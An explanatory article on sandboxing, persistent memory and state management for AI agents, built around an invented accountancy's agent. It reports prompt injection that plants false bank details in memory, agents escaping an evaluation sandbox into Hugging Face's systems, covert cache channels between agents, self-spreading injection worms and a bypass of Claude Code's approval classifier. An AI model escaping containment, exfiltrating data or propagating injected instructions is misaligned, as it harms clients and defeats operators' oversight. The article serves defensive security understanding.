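# Sandboxes with private computation and persistent memory for AI agents: security and sovereignty trade-offs

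## What is an agent sandbox, and what does it mean for an agent to remember?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so the model can run commands, change files or email customers as well as answer questions. An agent sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and computing resources the agent can reach. Developers use sandboxes because models make mistakes and because often nobody reads a command before it runs. An agent that works for the same person or firm over months also needs persistent memory, which is information stored outside the model for later runs to read. If that memory is on another company's computer, the person or firm may also want private computation, which lets the computer process the data without letting its operator read it.

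Combining a sandbox, private computation and persistent memory is harder than building any one of them. A sandbox limits damage best if it can be deleted after each job, but the agent's memory has to be kept to be useful. If the owner hides that memory from the hosting company, the company's staff can't inspect it and may not notice that the agent has begun to do harm.

### Why a language model forgets between calls

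A model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it receives. Answering a question does not change the weights, so the model retains nothing from the exchange. Anthropic describes the interface that programs use to call its Claude models as stateless by default, meaning that the calling program sends the full conversation history with each request. A long conversation is therefore a series of separate calls, each with a longer transcript than the one before. This works until the transcript exceeds the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. A new conversation starts without the earlier transcript.

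*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that developers build around models, calls this the continuity problem. An unaided model also tends to work out a long procedure from scratch each time, with varying results, and its interactions with outside services break easily if they are governed only by free-form prompting. The review's remedy for the continuity problem is to store information and retrieve it selectively. For example, a client's preference was never in the model's weights, so the surrounding software puts a sentence about it into the input.

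That surrounding software is the harness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, a paper on undoing agents' mistakes, set out how it works. The harness assembles a context, which is the working input for one call: instructions, earlier actions, the results of earlier tool use. It sends the context to the model and reads the output for a request to use a tool. It then runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the task ends. A session is one continuous run of this kind, after which the harness discards the working context. (The vocabulary is not settled. In Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, "session" means the append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a developer can reconstruct a run.)

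For an agent, remembering means only that the harness wrote text to storage, often because the model output an instruction to do so, and later put some of that text into a new context. Even an accurate note has no effect on behaviour if no harness loads it. The harness presents false notes to the model in the same way as true ones, unless it tracks where its notes came from.

### What a sandbox covers

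According to Guo and colleagues, the harness usually creates a container, an environment that the operating system isolates from other programs on the machine. It starts the container from an image holding the software the task requires, runs the agent's local commands inside it, and removes it when the task ends. Containers are one way to build a sandbox, and the alternatives differ in how well they isolate an agent.

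The sandbox boundary includes local files and running processes but not remote services, which limits what deleting or restoring a sandbox can achieve. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the user restores the sandbox to an earlier state, the report disappears but the agent's changes to the database remain.

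What the developer leaves outside the sandbox also matters. In an older design that Anthropic describes, the agent and the code it generated ran in the same container as the user's credentials, and if the container failed, the run ended too. Anthropic's newer hosted product runs the harness outside the sandbox, which keeps credentials away from generated code. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people host themselves, can be divided similarly. A long-running program called the Gateway holds the credentials, messaging connections and stored state, and passes tool requests into a sandbox. But according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default. The software is set up for one trusted operator and runs commands on the Gateway's own machine without asking. The standard container profile, which the operator can switch on, is much more restrictive, with no network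 access and a read-only root file system. Whether an OpenClaw agent is sandboxed therefore depends on how its operator configured it.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in material it reads as an instruction. The owner's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text in the same context, and the model can fail to tell them apart. No sandbox of this kind prevents prompt injection, but it limits which commands can succeed afterwards. It protects much less when the injected text asks for something the agent is allowed to do, such as writing a note to its own memory.

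### Memory on disk

A small accountancy, invented for illustration, has three accountants, about eighty clients and one agent, which the accountants set up in January on a rented cloud server. The agent reads the mail that clients send, sorts receipts, reconciles bank statements with the ledgers and drafts tax returns for an accountant to check. It is meant to do this for a year.

If the firm uses an OpenClaw-style agent, the agent's memory is mostly a folder of Markdown files, which are plain text with light formatting, readable in any text editor. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files, and OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains how the agent uses the ones that hold memory. The entries for the accountancy are made up.

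| File | What it holds | At the accountancy | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | "Never file a return without an accountant's approval" | Start of every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | "Be brief. Raise doubtful expenses" | Start of every session |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and a short self-description | The name it signs emails with | Start of a main session |
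| USER.md | The user profile: stable preferences, relationships and current projects, written as directives | "Send drafts before four o'clock" | Start of every session, within 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Curated long-term notes: lasting facts and decisions | "The bakery writes off its ovens over eight years" | Start of a private session with the owner, not in group chats |
| memory/ (one file per date) | Daily notes: observations and running detail | "Bakery's March statement is missing page two" | Today's and yesterday's when the user opens a fresh session by command; otherwise when the agent searches for them |

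The harness also limits how much it loads. OpenClaw's *System prompt* gives default limits of 20,000 characters for one file and 60,000 for all files together. If MEMORY.md grows past its limit, the file on disk stays whole, but only part of it is loaded into the context. By the autumn, the accountancy's agent could have a correct note about a client on disk and still draft that client's return without it. Other details vary with the underlying harness. For example, when OpenClaw runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model normally gets a pointer to MEMORY.md and has to look up the contents.

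Everything that carries over in OpenClaw is on disk, so its developers are right in one sense when they write that "there is no hidden state". But only some of it is in the Markdown files in the workspace folder. A separate database outside that folder holds the session transcripts, the search index and the agent's "standing intents", which are instructions for the agent to follow when a certain event occurs. Someone who reads every file in the folder will therefore miss some of what can shape the agent's next action, and moving only the folder to a new server leaves the transcripts behind.

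None of these files can enforce a rule. The model receives the line about approval in AGENTS.md as part of its input and will probably follow it. OpenClaw warns that memory can preserve the context of an approval but "does not enforce policy", and directs users to approval settings and sandboxing for hard controls. Anthropic gives the same warning about its coding agent, Claude Code, which loads the user's instructions and Claude's own notes at the start of every conversation. Claude treats both as context, so a developer who needs to block an action has to do it in the harness.

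The agent can also write to the files it reads. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on personal agents, describes the result as a feedback loop. Stored state shapes the context the agent acts on, and its actions may revise that state, so any task can change the starting point of the next. Some of this happens when no user is present. A scheduler can wake the agent to check the inbox, and OpenClaw runs a background process that promotes material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. Zhang and colleagues assume that users do not routinely inspect these files, which seems reasonable for the three accountants, since they are busy.

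### Whose interests differ

The accountants want an agent that keeps information about their clients, and they want to decide who else can read it. The agent was not chosen by the clients or by the clients' employees, whose salaries appear in the payrolls. Some of these people would prefer that it kept nothing, and an employee may never learn it exists.

The hosting company runs the server, and without private computation its administrators can in principle read whatever the agent stores or processes there. The company has reasons to look, since it has to deal with abuse of its machines. "Self-hosted" software can still run on a hosting company's servers. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a research group that ran its OpenClaw agents on virtual machines at Fly.io, a cloud provider. The company that supplies the model may be another outsider, and it receives every context the harness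 sends. Other tenants, the hosting company's other customers on the same hardware, need protection from the accountancy's agent and may also be a danger to it.

An outsider can attack an agent without having access to it. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker only sends one email. Their threat model includes only a user and a remote attacker, which suits their question, but the accountancy couldn't use it to assess its host. Governments can order the firm or the host to disclose data, and they also make the rules that protect the clients from both.

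Finally, the agent can do harm with no attacker involved. Guo and colleagues list deleted files, wrong software packages and incorrect database writes among ordinary errors. Calling the agent a hazard in this sense doesn't imply that it has or lacks interests.

A measure that protects one of these parties can expose another, and the word "sovereignty" often leaves unclear which party is meant. It can mean a person's or firm's power to decide who may read, move or delete its data, or be compelled to disclose it. It can also mean a state's jurisdiction over the data, or an agent's control of its own keys and stored state. In the extreme case, a self-sovereign agent can use that control to keep running without a human operator. One kind of sovereignty does not guarantee another. Storing the client files on a server in the accountancy's own country may put them under domestic courts, but it does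 not stop the host's staff from reading them. Encryption keys held only by the agent could keep the host from reading the files, but they would also lock out the accountants.

"Value accumulation" is also ambiguous. In the economic sense, the agent's notes are worth more in December than they were in March, because they now spare the firm from explaining eighty clients' habits again. The term can also refer to the values that the agent's behaviour expresses. An agent that questioned every doubtful expense in January might let most of them through by December, and a change in its files could be enough to cause this, without any change to the model's weights. The Bau Lab lists "values" among the contents of SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. A single line can fit both meanings. For example, "Do not query receipts under fifty pounds" records useful knowledge about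 how the firm works and also lowers the agent's standard of care.

### What the accountancy should throw away

Suppose that in March an email arrives that appears to come from a client's supplier. It contains a sentence saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and, in effect, instructing the agent to remember the new ones. The agent writes them into its notes. That week it also installs a faulty program for reading scanned receipts and, through its own error, records the wrong tax treatment for a client's vans.

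If the firm deletes the whole environment every night, it removes the false bank details, the faulty program and the mistake about the vans. It also removes what the agent learned about the bakery's ovens and everything else, so the agent starts each day as it did in January. If the firm keeps the environment, the agent's knowledge builds up, but the three errors remain. In December, the false bank details may be a line in a long file, written in the same style as the true ones. Restoring a saved copy from February would remove the false details but lose ten months' work, and someone would first have to notice that something was wrong and work out when it began.

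An obvious compromise is to delete the sandbox and keep the notes. Whether the firm can do this depends on where the notes are stored. OpenClaw's default workspace is a folder on the host machine, whereas NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* describes a deployment that keeps the same Markdown files in the sandbox's own file system, so deleting the sandbox deletes the memory unless somebody has copied it out. If the notes are stored outside, the nightly deletion removes the faulty program but leaves the bank details and the tax error, which are in the notes. If the agent has already sent a payment to the false account, neither arrangement can reverse it, because the payment went through a remote service.

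## How well do different sandboxes isolate an agent?

When the accountancy's agent runs its receipt-scanning program, the program has to make a system call to open a file, send data or start another program. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the program is malicious, it would normally start its escape with a system call too. Sandbox designs differ mainly in which kernel receives the request and how much of the host machine can be reached through that kernel.

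### One system call in four designs

In a Linux container, a program's requests go to the host's kernel, which also serves every other program on the machine. The kernel isolates the program using namespaces and control groups (cgroups). Namespaces give it a separate view of files, processes and network connections, so it cannot even name a folder outside the container. Cgroups cap the memory and processor time it can use. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the shared kernel or a mistake by the operator, such as exposing a sensitive host folder to the container. Containers need few resources because they don't run a second kernel, and they start almost as quickly as ordinary programs.

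gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places another kernel in between. This kernel is itself an ordinary program on the host. It intercepts the container's system calls, answers most of them itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host. An attacker therefore has to break gVisor and then do damage through the few host calls that remain. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a post on the project's own site, run OpenClaw as root, the all-powerful administrator account. They consider this safe because root inside a gVisor sandbox has no such power over the host. The price is extra work on each intercepted call and some incompatibility, since gVisor has to imitate Linux. Perot and Chen report that compatibility has improved a great deal, but they still had to work around gVisor's networking to run a web-crawling tool.

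A microVM gives the program its own full Linux kernel, inside a virtual machine that the processor keeps separate from the host. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, and Kata Containers both work this way, though Kata Containers presents the virtual machine to other software as if it were a container. When the program opens a file, such as a receipt, the guest kernel handles the call. Requests reach the host only when the guest needs a disk or a network card, and they go through a small program called a virtual machine monitor. To reach the host, an attacker who has taken over the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in the monitor, the host's virtualisation code or the processor.

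Firecracker's project page advertises start-up in as little as 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MiB of memory overhead per machine, not counting what the guest's kernel and programs use. For a small firm, the bigger obstacle may be that a microVM needs the processor's virtualisation features. A rented server is often a virtual machine already, and its provider may not make those features available. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests sandboxes on his weblog, had this problem when he asked Claude to try out a microVM tool. Claude was running in a cloud environment that was itself a Firecracker guest and could not start another virtual machine.

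An operating-system process sandbox runs the program as a normal process on the host, and the host's kernel checks the program's requests against rules fixed beforehand. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and Landlock and seccomp do it on Linux. The rules might allow reading and writing in one project folder but block all access to the folder that holds saved passwords. The process can't loosen the rules once they apply. To escape, an attacker needs a kernel flaw, as with a container, or a gap in the rules, and gaps are easy to leave on a machine full of its owner's files. The sandbox adds almost no start-up time or memory use.

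A company may use several of these designs across its products. According to Willison's summary of Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Claude.ai runs code in gVisor, Claude Code on a user's own machine uses Seatbelt or the Linux tool Bubblewrap, and Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs in a full virtual machine.

A check inside the harness is weaker than any of the four sandboxes. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one designed around security. In every agent, the code that decides which files the agent may open runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes control of the text-processing code can bypass the file check. Operating systems solved this problem long ago by separating privileges, and Pirch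 and colleagues think such established techniques would fix many, but not all, of the agents' weaknesses.

### What isolation leaves open

During Perot and Chen's demonstration, OpenClaw took a screenshot of gVisor's home page but could not show it in its own chat window, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. gVisor worked as designed throughout, but an agent with the same open network connection could have sent out a client's payslip instead.

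A network allowlist names the destinations that a sandbox may contact and blocks the rest. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's red team lists blocking access to arbitrary sites as mandatory against prompt injection, and a separate kernel only as recommended. An allowlist can offer almost no protection if it depends on a setting that asks programs to send their traffic through a filter, because a program can ignore the setting and open its own connection. Enforcing the allowlist in the host's kernel avoids this. A filter that sees only addresses can't let the agent download from a site while stopping it from uploading there. That requires a filter that decrypts and reads each request.

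Credentials need separate treatment, because an agent that holds a password can copy it into a file or an email. According to Willison, Deno Sandbox, a hosted product, prevents this by giving the code in the sandbox only a placeholder. When the code sends a request to an approved service, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential. Neither the agent nor anyone who hijacks it can copy the credential, but the agent can still use it for anything the service permits, so a credential with broad powers remains dangerous. In November 2026 Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers that offer similar substitution and an allowlist. These servers keep the agent outside the sandbox and send in only its code.

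A program that endlessly copies itself can bring down a host without escaping its sandbox, so the host has to cap the sandbox's processor time, memory and disk space. Limits set inside the sandbox won't stop an agent that has administrator rights there.

None of these controls covers what an agent does with access it legitimately has. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. The accountancy has the same problem with email, because an allowlist that admits the mail server also lets the agent send a draft return to the wrong client.

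Developers have tried several ways to control individual actions, and all of them have weaknesses. Asking a person to approve each action works until the person starts approving without reading, and NVIDIA's red team gives this risk as a reason for more automation. Lists of safe commands are easy to get around. In March, Willison reported that an agent from the data company Snowflake had run malicious code hidden in a type of command that it could run without approval. Anthropic's automatic approval mode for Claude Code uses a classifier to judge actions, and in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude's attempt. A policy written for structured requests ("may create a draft, may not send it") is harder to evade, because rephrasing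 a command does not change the requested operation.

### A score for each layer

With so many separate controls, the word "sandboxed" tells a buyer very little. This was the complaint of georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a scheme published in March 2026 that scores products on seven layers. Its strength scale runs from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the restriction.
- 1: the program in the sandbox can ignore or bypass it.
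- 2: separate software enforces it, but the operator can change it while the agent runs.
- 3: the kernel enforces it and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- 4: the thing to be protected is absent from the sandbox, as when there is no network device.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can set the control, and tags record where the product runs. The table gives the strength scores for E2B, which rents out Firecracker microVMs; Claude Code, running on a user's own machine; and nono, a sandbox for local agents.

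| Layer | What it covers | E2B | Claude Code | nono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Resource limits | Whether the agent can exhaust the machine | 4 | not covered | not covered |
| 3. File system | What it can read, write and delete | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Network | What it can communicate with | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Credentials | Whether it can see or leak secrets | 1 | 1 | 3 |
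| 6. Actions | Whether it can carry out destructive operations | not covered | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Records | Whether the operator can see what it did | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scheme also names seven threats and the layers that defend against each. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that a product addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 on files, network and credentials. E2B and Claude Code both fail on credentials. E2B has one of the strongest sandboxes on the list, but an agent inside it can read the secrets it is given.

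A buyer can combine products and take the higher score at each layer. This scoring seems too generous to me, because the same action may not pass through both products.

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the taxonomy's scoring guide, warns that any control enforced inside a sandbox fails once a program escapes from it. For isolation, the guide gives a plain container 2, process sandboxes and gVisor 3, and a microVM 4. gVisor gets the same score as process sandboxes although it exposes much less of the host's kernel. The scores describe the kind of barrier, not how many flaws it has, and the Coder executive notes that nearly all of them are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests.

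### Where the boundary gave way in 2026

*The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) reports on research that the security company Pillar Security published in July. The agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later acted on. The boundary therefore includes every outside program that uses the agent's files. A stronger kernel barrier would not have helped, because files in a shared folder outlive even a microVM. NVIDIA's red team wants the sandbox to stop agents from writing to configuration files anywhere, including in their own workspace. The accountancy should also be careful, because its staff open the agent's spreadsheets on their own computers.

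In October the security start-up AIR described a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that data could reach an unapproved server through an approved one. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw and said Vercel needed time to develop a fix. An allowlist controls only which servers the sandbox contacts directly, so its safety depends on how each approved server behaves.

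Shared hardware also limits isolation. OpenAI set its own agents to attack copies of its research systems, and agents in separate microVMs exchanged test secrets through the hardware they shared, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. OpenAI had asked the agents to do this, and in most of these tests it had pointed them to the channel or supplied a protocol. Most of the channels were slow. The result means that two microVMs on the same physical machine are not fully separate, so a customer who needs full separation would have to pay for separate machines. Because both sides had to cooperate, it does not mean that one customer's agent can read another's files at will.

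The best-known failure was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts the incident in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). The agents got out through a server for software packages, the only network exit that OpenAI had allowed them. That server was part of the sandbox's boundary, so its flaws became flaws in the sandbox. The incident is weak evidence about which of the four designs is strongest, because OpenAI first publicly described the environment as "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, as the Coder executive points out.

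### Does sandboxing suffice?

Green, who presents himself as a referee of other people's arguments, sets out one in which an attack spreads between agents without any of them escaping its sandbox. During training runs, OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but found they could leave each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage Willison quotes, Green describes the same thing happening between different people's personal agents through email, Slack or shared documents. Text that hijacks an agent, and an agent that passes the text on, together make up a computer worm. The accountancy's agent reads and answers clients' mail, and some clients may have their own agents, so a hostile message could in principle travel between them while every sandbox stayed intact. Green writes that OpenAI's researchers have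 shown that models will spread self-replicating injections, but that nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

Others blame poor construction. The Coder executive, whose company sells development environments and so has an interest, calls the escape a red herring and argues that the July incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable tools, and that people are surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew about the danger and failed to take basic precautions.

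Several incidents fit this view. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. On 20 September an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot through a misconfigured name-lookup service, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. Green writes that even in the July case, an OpenAI team had seen an agent posting messages to others in late May and did nothing about it.

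But careful configuration can't remove flaws that nobody knows about, and the agents in July used several. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August post by the security firm Trail of Bits, which tested a model specialised in hacking and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine could not contain it. Even an ordinary feature such as a display gave the model more to attack. This favours microVMs, which leave out most such features, though OpenAI's tests also found vulnerabilities in several microVM projects. The attackers in those tests had the advantage of source code and configuration details that an outsider would usually lack. It is hard to judge from outside how much the July escape depended on the agents' skill. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, finds the companies' accounts plausible but says in *When AI goes rogue* (Harvard Gazette, 2026)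 that the public can't fully verify them.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now puts restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and monitors all internal use of models with tools. Its agents practise browsing on a stored copy of web pages. Diario TI adds that a few outside connections remain to run the experiments, and that external evaluators had not verified all of the fixes.

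The accountancy can't copy the most important of these measures, because its agent would be useless without access to clients' mail. The firm also faces more ordinary dangers than a laboratory does, chiefly hostile emails and bad programs. The configuration argument is strong here, because a short allowlist, keys held outside the sandbox and a rule that the agent may only write drafts would prevent most of the damage. Green's worm would still get through, since it travels in the mail that the firm uses the agent to read and answer.

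## How does an agent's state survive the end of a session?

When a session ends, the harness discards the agent's working context and often deletes the sandbox. Unless the sandbox keeps running, anything the agent will need next time must already be saved elsewhere. The accountancy's agent leaves behind four kinds of state, and a snapshot (a saved copy of a sandbox) captures only some of them.

| Kind of state | Example at the accountancy | Does a snapshot capture it? |
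|---|---|---|
| Running processes | The receipt scanner, halfway through a batch | Only if it includes the machine's memory |
| Files | Spreadsheets and installed programs | Only if it includes the disk |
| Changes in outside services | A sent email, a payment, an entry in an online ledger | No |
| Notes for later | The line about the bakery's ovens | Only if the notes are in the sandbox |

A snapshot covers different things in different products. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fast saving and restoring, lists Firecracker's own snapshot as covering memory but not the disk, which needs a separate copy. It also explains why the two copies have to match. If the files go back to Monday's version while the receipt scanner keeps running, the scanner's memory still holds the contents of files that no longer exist. If only the scanner goes back, its memory doesn't reflect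 later changes to the files.

### Leaving the sandbox running

The simplest way to keep state is not to end the sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek does this while it trains agents. One unit of its platform serves about three million sandboxes a day. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes and the median microVM 15.5 minutes, but one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

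For most of that time the agent is waiting for the model. About 90% of the sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested, so hundreds or thousands of them can share a server. Memory is harder to share, because an idle sandbox still occupies it. DSec therefore pauses a training job's sandboxes when that job loses its processors to another job. It freezes a container's processes and moves their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot and shuts it down. The next command automatically resumes either kind of sandbox.

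An earlier version of DeepSeek's system lost the agent's control program whenever a training job stopped, although the sandbox survived. To catch up, the system went through a log of past commands and reused the recorded result of each completed one, because rerunning a command could have repeated its side effects. DeepSeek has since moved the control program onto DSec, where it survives along with the sandbox.

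Most of these sandboxes last minutes, but the accountancy's agent has to last a year, and server failures and software updates in that time would end any running process. The firm can leave its sandbox running during the day, but it also needs a saved copy of the agent's state.

### Saving only what changed

Saving a snapshot of a whole virtual machine requires pausing it, and restoring the snapshot means waiting for the machine to respond again. Dong and colleagues measured two products on their own server. E2B took an average of 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore, and CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. Both were already copying only the parts of memory and disk that had changed.

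A second is nothing for a firm that saves once a night. It matters in tree search, where an agent tries several next steps, tests the results and goes back to the most promising earlier point. The searches that Dong and colleagues studied averaged 26 saves and 28 restores each. Very little changed between saves: about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the files. Their system, DeltaBox, is built around this observation. It saves a checkpoint as follows:

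1. The agent finishes an action and sends its context to the model. DeltaBox works while the agent waits for the reply.
2. DeltaBox duplicates the agent's process and freezes the duplicate as a template. The two share the same memory, and Linux copies a piece of it only when one of them changes that piece. In the background, DeltaBox also writes the changed memory to disk as a fallback.
3. The file system is a stack of layers, of which only the top one accepts changes. DeltaBox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it, so later edits leave the frozen files as they were.
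4. When the template and the frozen files both exist, DeltaBox registers them as one checkpoint. If it crashes before this step, no half-finished checkpoint is available to restore.

To restore a saved state, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches back to the old stack of layers and duplicates the template to create a new process. The new process receives its next command only after both the files and the memory are restored. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 milliseconds if DeltaBox has discarded the template to free memory and has to load the copy from disk.

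Dong and colleagues replayed twelve recorded searches on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. E2B and CubeSandbox spent 39–51% of the run time managing state, while DeltaBox spent 1–2%. The searches finished on DeltaBox in between half and two-thirds of the time they took on the other two systems. Every system replayed the same actions, so the result doesn't show that the agent fixed more bugs.

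DeltaBox gives up some isolation for this speed, because it runs many attempts inside one virtual machine, where they share a kernel, while E2B and CubeSandbox give each attempt its own virtual machine. DeltaBox also saves only the files in the task's own folder, so a rollback would not remove the faulty receipt scanner if the accountancy's agent had installed it elsewhere on the machine.

### Restarting from saved files

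It is also possible to save no processes at all. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, describe a system that deletes idle sandboxes and later rebuilds them from a standard image and a set of saved files. They found that keeping the sandbox was faster when one agent ran alone. With twenty agents on the server, the idle sandboxes took up so much memory that this advantage disappeared. TenonAgent therefore keeps sandboxes while memory is plentiful and deletes them when it runs short, but only if four conditions hold:

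- A controller outside the sandbox holds the conversation and the record of progress.
- No later action depends on a program, connection or command-line session that an earlier action left open.
- All file changes that have to last are in designated folders.
- The latest action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the outcome.

The controller then blocks new actions, copies the designated folders to durable storage and writes a recovery record. It deletes the sandbox only after every earlier step has succeeded. If a later rebuild fails, the controller keeps the agent blocked and tries again, so the agent can't resume with only some of its files.

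For the accountancy, this resembles deleting the sandbox every night and keeping the notes, and it has the same weakness. False bank details saved in a designated folder come back at every restart, because the four conditions cover whether the agent can resume, not whether its files can be trusted.

### Undoing changes elsewhere

None of these methods can restore the online ledger, but Planarian, a system built by Guo and colleagues, can in some cases. It saves a "statepoint", which combines a snapshot of the sandbox with a position in the list of calls the agent has made to outside services. Those calls pass through a proxy. When the agent changes a database, the proxy copies the affected rows, makes the change and records which rows it changed, all in a single transaction. To roll back, Planarian reverses the calls made since the statepoint, latest first, then restores the files and then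 the processes. In a test on 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the completion time.

The prototype handles only SQL databases, and it refuses any request it can't reverse. By the same rule, a proxy for a bank would have to refuse most payments, because the sender usually can't take them back. Dong and colleagues mention deferring the output instead. At the accountancy, payments could wait in a queue until someone had checked them.

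Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses. Three accountants work in the same ledger as their agent, so if one of them corrected an entry after the agent had changed it, a rollback could restore the old row and erase the correction.

Rolling back doesn't rewind the agent's context. Guo and colleagues chose this so that the agent would know what it had already tried. Planarian supplies a notice of the rollback because the history now describes files that no longer exist. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier points with this knowledge scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. But an email containing a prompt injection also stays in the context after a rollback, so someone using Planarian to recover from an attack would have to start a fresh context as well.

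### From one session's notes to the next

An agent's notes go through four steps: the harness writes something down, consolidates it with what is already stored, retrieves part of it later and gives that part to the model to use. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on memory, describe the cycle in two lines of notation:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

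The memory left by session t−1 is Mₜ₋₁, and the user's new request is xₜ. The retrieval function ρ uses both to select cₜ, the stored text that session t will read. The harness combines this text with the request before the model starts. After the session, the update function U uses the session's full record τₜ to turn Mₜ₋₁ into Mₜ. Memory starts empty, and a lesson from session t is first available in session t+1.

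Suppose an accountant asks the agent to draft the bakery's return. A typical ρ would search for notes similar to the request and return the one about the ovens. Afterwards U might extract a new fact from the session. It might also consolidate the memory by linking that fact to the bakery's other notes or merging two notes that overlap. Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems that do this differently, so the same session can leave different memories in different systems. For example, Mem0 extracts separate facts, whereas Graphiti builds a graph of people and things and the relations between them.

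If the bakery's return is wrong in December, any of the steps could be at fault. The harness may never have saved the fact, or U may have merged the bakery with another client of a similar name. The search may have missed the note, or the model may have read it without using it. Checking whether the note exists on disk can rule out only some of these faults.

Yang and colleagues remove the retrieved text from the session's record before passing the record to U. Otherwise the system could store an old note again each time a session used it.

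OpenClaw fits this notation only loosely, because its agent can write notes during a session and the harness loads MEMORY.md regardless of the request.

### Compaction

A task can outgrow the context window before it ends. Compaction lets the task continue by replacing the older part of the context with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. The model's next output then depends only on the summary and the recent part of the context. The agent can recover a detail that the summary left out only if the harness has kept the transcript and the agent looks it up.

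An agent might reconcile a year of a bakery's bank statements in one long session. Its context is full by the time it reaches September, so the earlier work is compacted into a summary that reads "January to August reconciled". The summary omits that March's statement is missing page two, so the agent finishes the year without asking for the page. A later compaction will summarise this summary, which makes the omission harder to notice.

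If the harness runs outside the sandbox, restoring the sandbox wouldn't bring the detail back, because the snapshot never contained the context. The agent could have avoided the problem by recording the missing page in its notes as soon as it noticed. Compaction makes good note-taking important within a session as well as between sessions.

### Secrets and copies

A snapshot that includes memory also includes any passwords and encryption keys that programs were holding there. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, which documents Amazon's rented microVMs, lists the memory of running processes as part of a snapshot. A key that would have been lost when the machine shut down is now in a stored file, and anyone who can read the file may be able to extract it.

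Sandboxes started from one snapshot can also produce the same "random" numbers, as *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains. A random-number generator computes each number from its internal state, and every copy starts with the same state. Two copies can therefore choose the same encryption key. They can also reuse a number that an encryption scheme requires to be new every time, which can expose the encrypted messages. According to *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021), the copies may also have the same memory layout. Operating systems randomise that layout to make attacks harder, and an attacker who discovers it in one copy then knows it for the others.

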